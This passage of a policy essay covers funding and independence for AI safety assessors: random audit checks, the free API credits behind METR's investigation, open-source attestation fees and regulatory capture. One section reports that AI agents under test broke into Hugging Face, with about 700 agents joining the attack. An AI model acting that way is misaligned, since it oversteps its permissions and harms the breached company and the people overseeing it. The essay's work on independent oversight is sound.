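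Rechecking the classifier is much more like remeasuring a smokestack's emissions. A tester can keep release 2.3 unchanged and cheaply rerun it on the same 30,000 posts. If an assessor has reported no false alarms and the regulator's engineer finds 40, someone has made a mistake or lied. A regulator could therefore apply Gujarat's 20% rule to filters and automated benchmarks, and fully repeat complex investigations only in cases that look suspicious.

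The rule also works better when an assessor does many audits. If each report has a one-in-five chance of a check, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports will face at least one check with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

If an AI assessor falsifies three reports, the chance that the regulator checks any of them is only about 49%. The regulator would have to check a larger share of a small assessor's work or use cheaper tests of honesty, such as planted faults. Planted faults resemble a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that Duflo and colleagues mention.

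Random assignment also needs some adjustment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could take the same kinds of reading. AI assessors specialise, so a random draw might send experts on biological weapons to review a propaganda filter. A regulator could draw at random from the assessors qualified for each type of tool. It could also make assignments last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where auditors need time to learn about a client.

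Better information reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to act on it. A voluntary scheme might get honest reports about a bad filter but have no power to make anyone replace it.

### An investigation that ran on the subject's credits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth, mostly because they needed AI to help read about 1,300 very long records of agents' work.

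That is eight times what Inspect Evals raised in its appeal, and it covered six days on OpenAI's premises and related work. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their market price, but without them an assessor would have had to find the money or read far fewer records. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press item on the website of SB 813's author, notes that the model used in the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

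METR depends on such gifts in its other work too. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen a key to one of its accounts and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of free credits from a model developer. METR's staff did not notice because they were accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages.

SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not remove an assessor's dependence on the company it reviews. The ban would stop OpenAI from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the bill allows an ordinary market-rate fee, which METR's own policy forbids, and does not mention free credits. The text GovBuddy reproduces also requires the state to consider whether an assessor has any "operational or management dependence" on the company. Read strictly, that phrase might cover an assessor that could not work without the company's credits.

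The larger risk is that a company might not cooperate next time. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the terms. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

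Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about the pressure, writing that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgement while they drafted and edited the report and negotiated the redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the redactions they noted. The report was unflattering, describing about 700 agents joining an attack, but readers can't know what the investigators would have written if they had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

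A common fund could buy the $400,000 of credits, but most of the money might go back to OpenAI, which could still refuse to share its records. A law could do more by requiring developers to give assigned investigators access at a fixed price. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, went further and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. The reader argued that if companies would not grant this voluntarily, lawmakers should consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents.

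### Charging for open-source attestations

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which allows signed security statements for open-source software, a project might receive money as well as spend it, because manufacturers could pay for a statement that saves them work.

Supporters see this as a way to fund maintenance. The Eclipse Foundation's *Joint Statement*, which gives the Open Regulatory Compliance group's position, says manufacturers' money should go "directly and transparently to each open source project".

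The group's members had argued about the price in October 2025, in an Eclipse Foundation mailing-list discussion titled *Kicking off the CRA Attestations project*. Greg Wallace, who had led similar work for the open-source operating system FreeBSD, opposed charging only what a statement costs to produce. He cited Harvard research that put the cost of producing widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion and the cost to users of replacing it at $8.8 trillion. He proposed a fee based on each manufacturer's annual turnover, comparing open source to a fishery where boats may pay a percentage of the value of their catch.

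If the fee for the classifier were 0.001% of revenue, a video site with $10 billion in revenue would pay $100,000 and a forum with $200,000 would pay $2. The volunteers could then pay for their review and hire an engineer, but they would depend on the video site for nearly all their income.

Steve Millidge, another participant, asked whether a project that withheld a statement from those who didn't pay would in effect be selling a commercial product, and so take on all the duties of a manufacturer. He also worried that established projects could charge but new ones would struggle to attract users. A new project might offer free statements and start charging once companies depended on it. A third participant replied that a statement does not change the software's licence, and that manufacturers have to check their components with or without one. Tobie Langel doubted that statements would bring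 in much money, because companies rarely pay for things that projects already do for free or that anyone can see.

Neag objects to "pay-to-comply" altogether. He accepts that foundations need funding but argues that fees tied to compliance would act as a tax on open source. Buyers would see well-funded projects as certified and the rest as unreliable, whatever the quality of their code. Foundations would have a reason to help their paying members first, and power would be concentrated in a few rich organisations.

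The free basic statements the group wants would soften this split but probably not prevent it. As a partial remedy, Wallace suggested putting any surplus into a general fund for open source. If that fund also paid for reviews of poorer projects, the classifier could earn the same certificate as a tool with a rich sponsor.

For safety tools, it would be better to charge for the work than for access to the result. A company could pay for a faster review, a test in another language or help with installation. The certificate and the evidence should stay public so that the forum and anyone harmed by the tool can see what the approval covered.

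### Capture of projects and regulators

A company can also influence an approval without paying the assessor, by shaping the test. This is a form of capture, in which an organisation that should serve the public comes to serve an industry or company instead.

Suppose the chatbot company hires two of the dozen volunteers to work full-time on their test set. The two soon do most of the work, and the company's filter catches 95% of English propaganda but only 60% of Arabic. If the test has 900 English posts and 100 Arabic ones, the filter scores

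0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

With equal numbers of each, it would score 77.5%. Every label could be correct, and the two engineers may simply have collected the posts that were easiest to find. Because the test set is public, an outsider could count the Arabic posts and object, but the maintainers who would receive the objection work for the company.

The project could limit how many maintainers come from one employer, require them to state who pays them, and publish its reasons when it rejects an objection. The regulator shouldn't rely on these measures alone. It could require separate results for each language and ask someone outside the project to write part of the test. ONC's rule that applicants describe how they handled public comments would also help, but only if people outside the industry had commented.

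The same companies may also advise the regulator, for example through SB 813's working groups. Their engineers are worth including because they know how the systems work and may spot a rival's attempt to favour its own product. But competitors can share an interest in cheap, easy tests. A company can also pay its engineers to attend every meeting, while a volunteer would have to take time off work. The law does not limit companies' share of seats or require members to disclose their interests, although the state could add such rules.

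If the chatbot company's engineers both maintained the test set and sat on the working group that recommended it, the regulator might mistake one company's preference for agreement between two independent groups. The state should ask members which methods they or their employers helped write, and keep them out of decisions on those methods. It could also pay volunteers and civil society groups to attend, and publish the advice it receives. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a similar rule could cover the regulator's staff.

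These measures have much less evidence behind them than Gujarat's payment reform. Gujarat's old system limited how long an auditor could serve one plant and threatened dishonest auditors with removal, but false reporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid the auditors. A regulator should therefore test its own rules for capture. For example, it could have two groups of assessors review the same tools, one using the recommended method and the other a method of its choice, and investigate if the recommended method consistently favoured the companies that helped write it.
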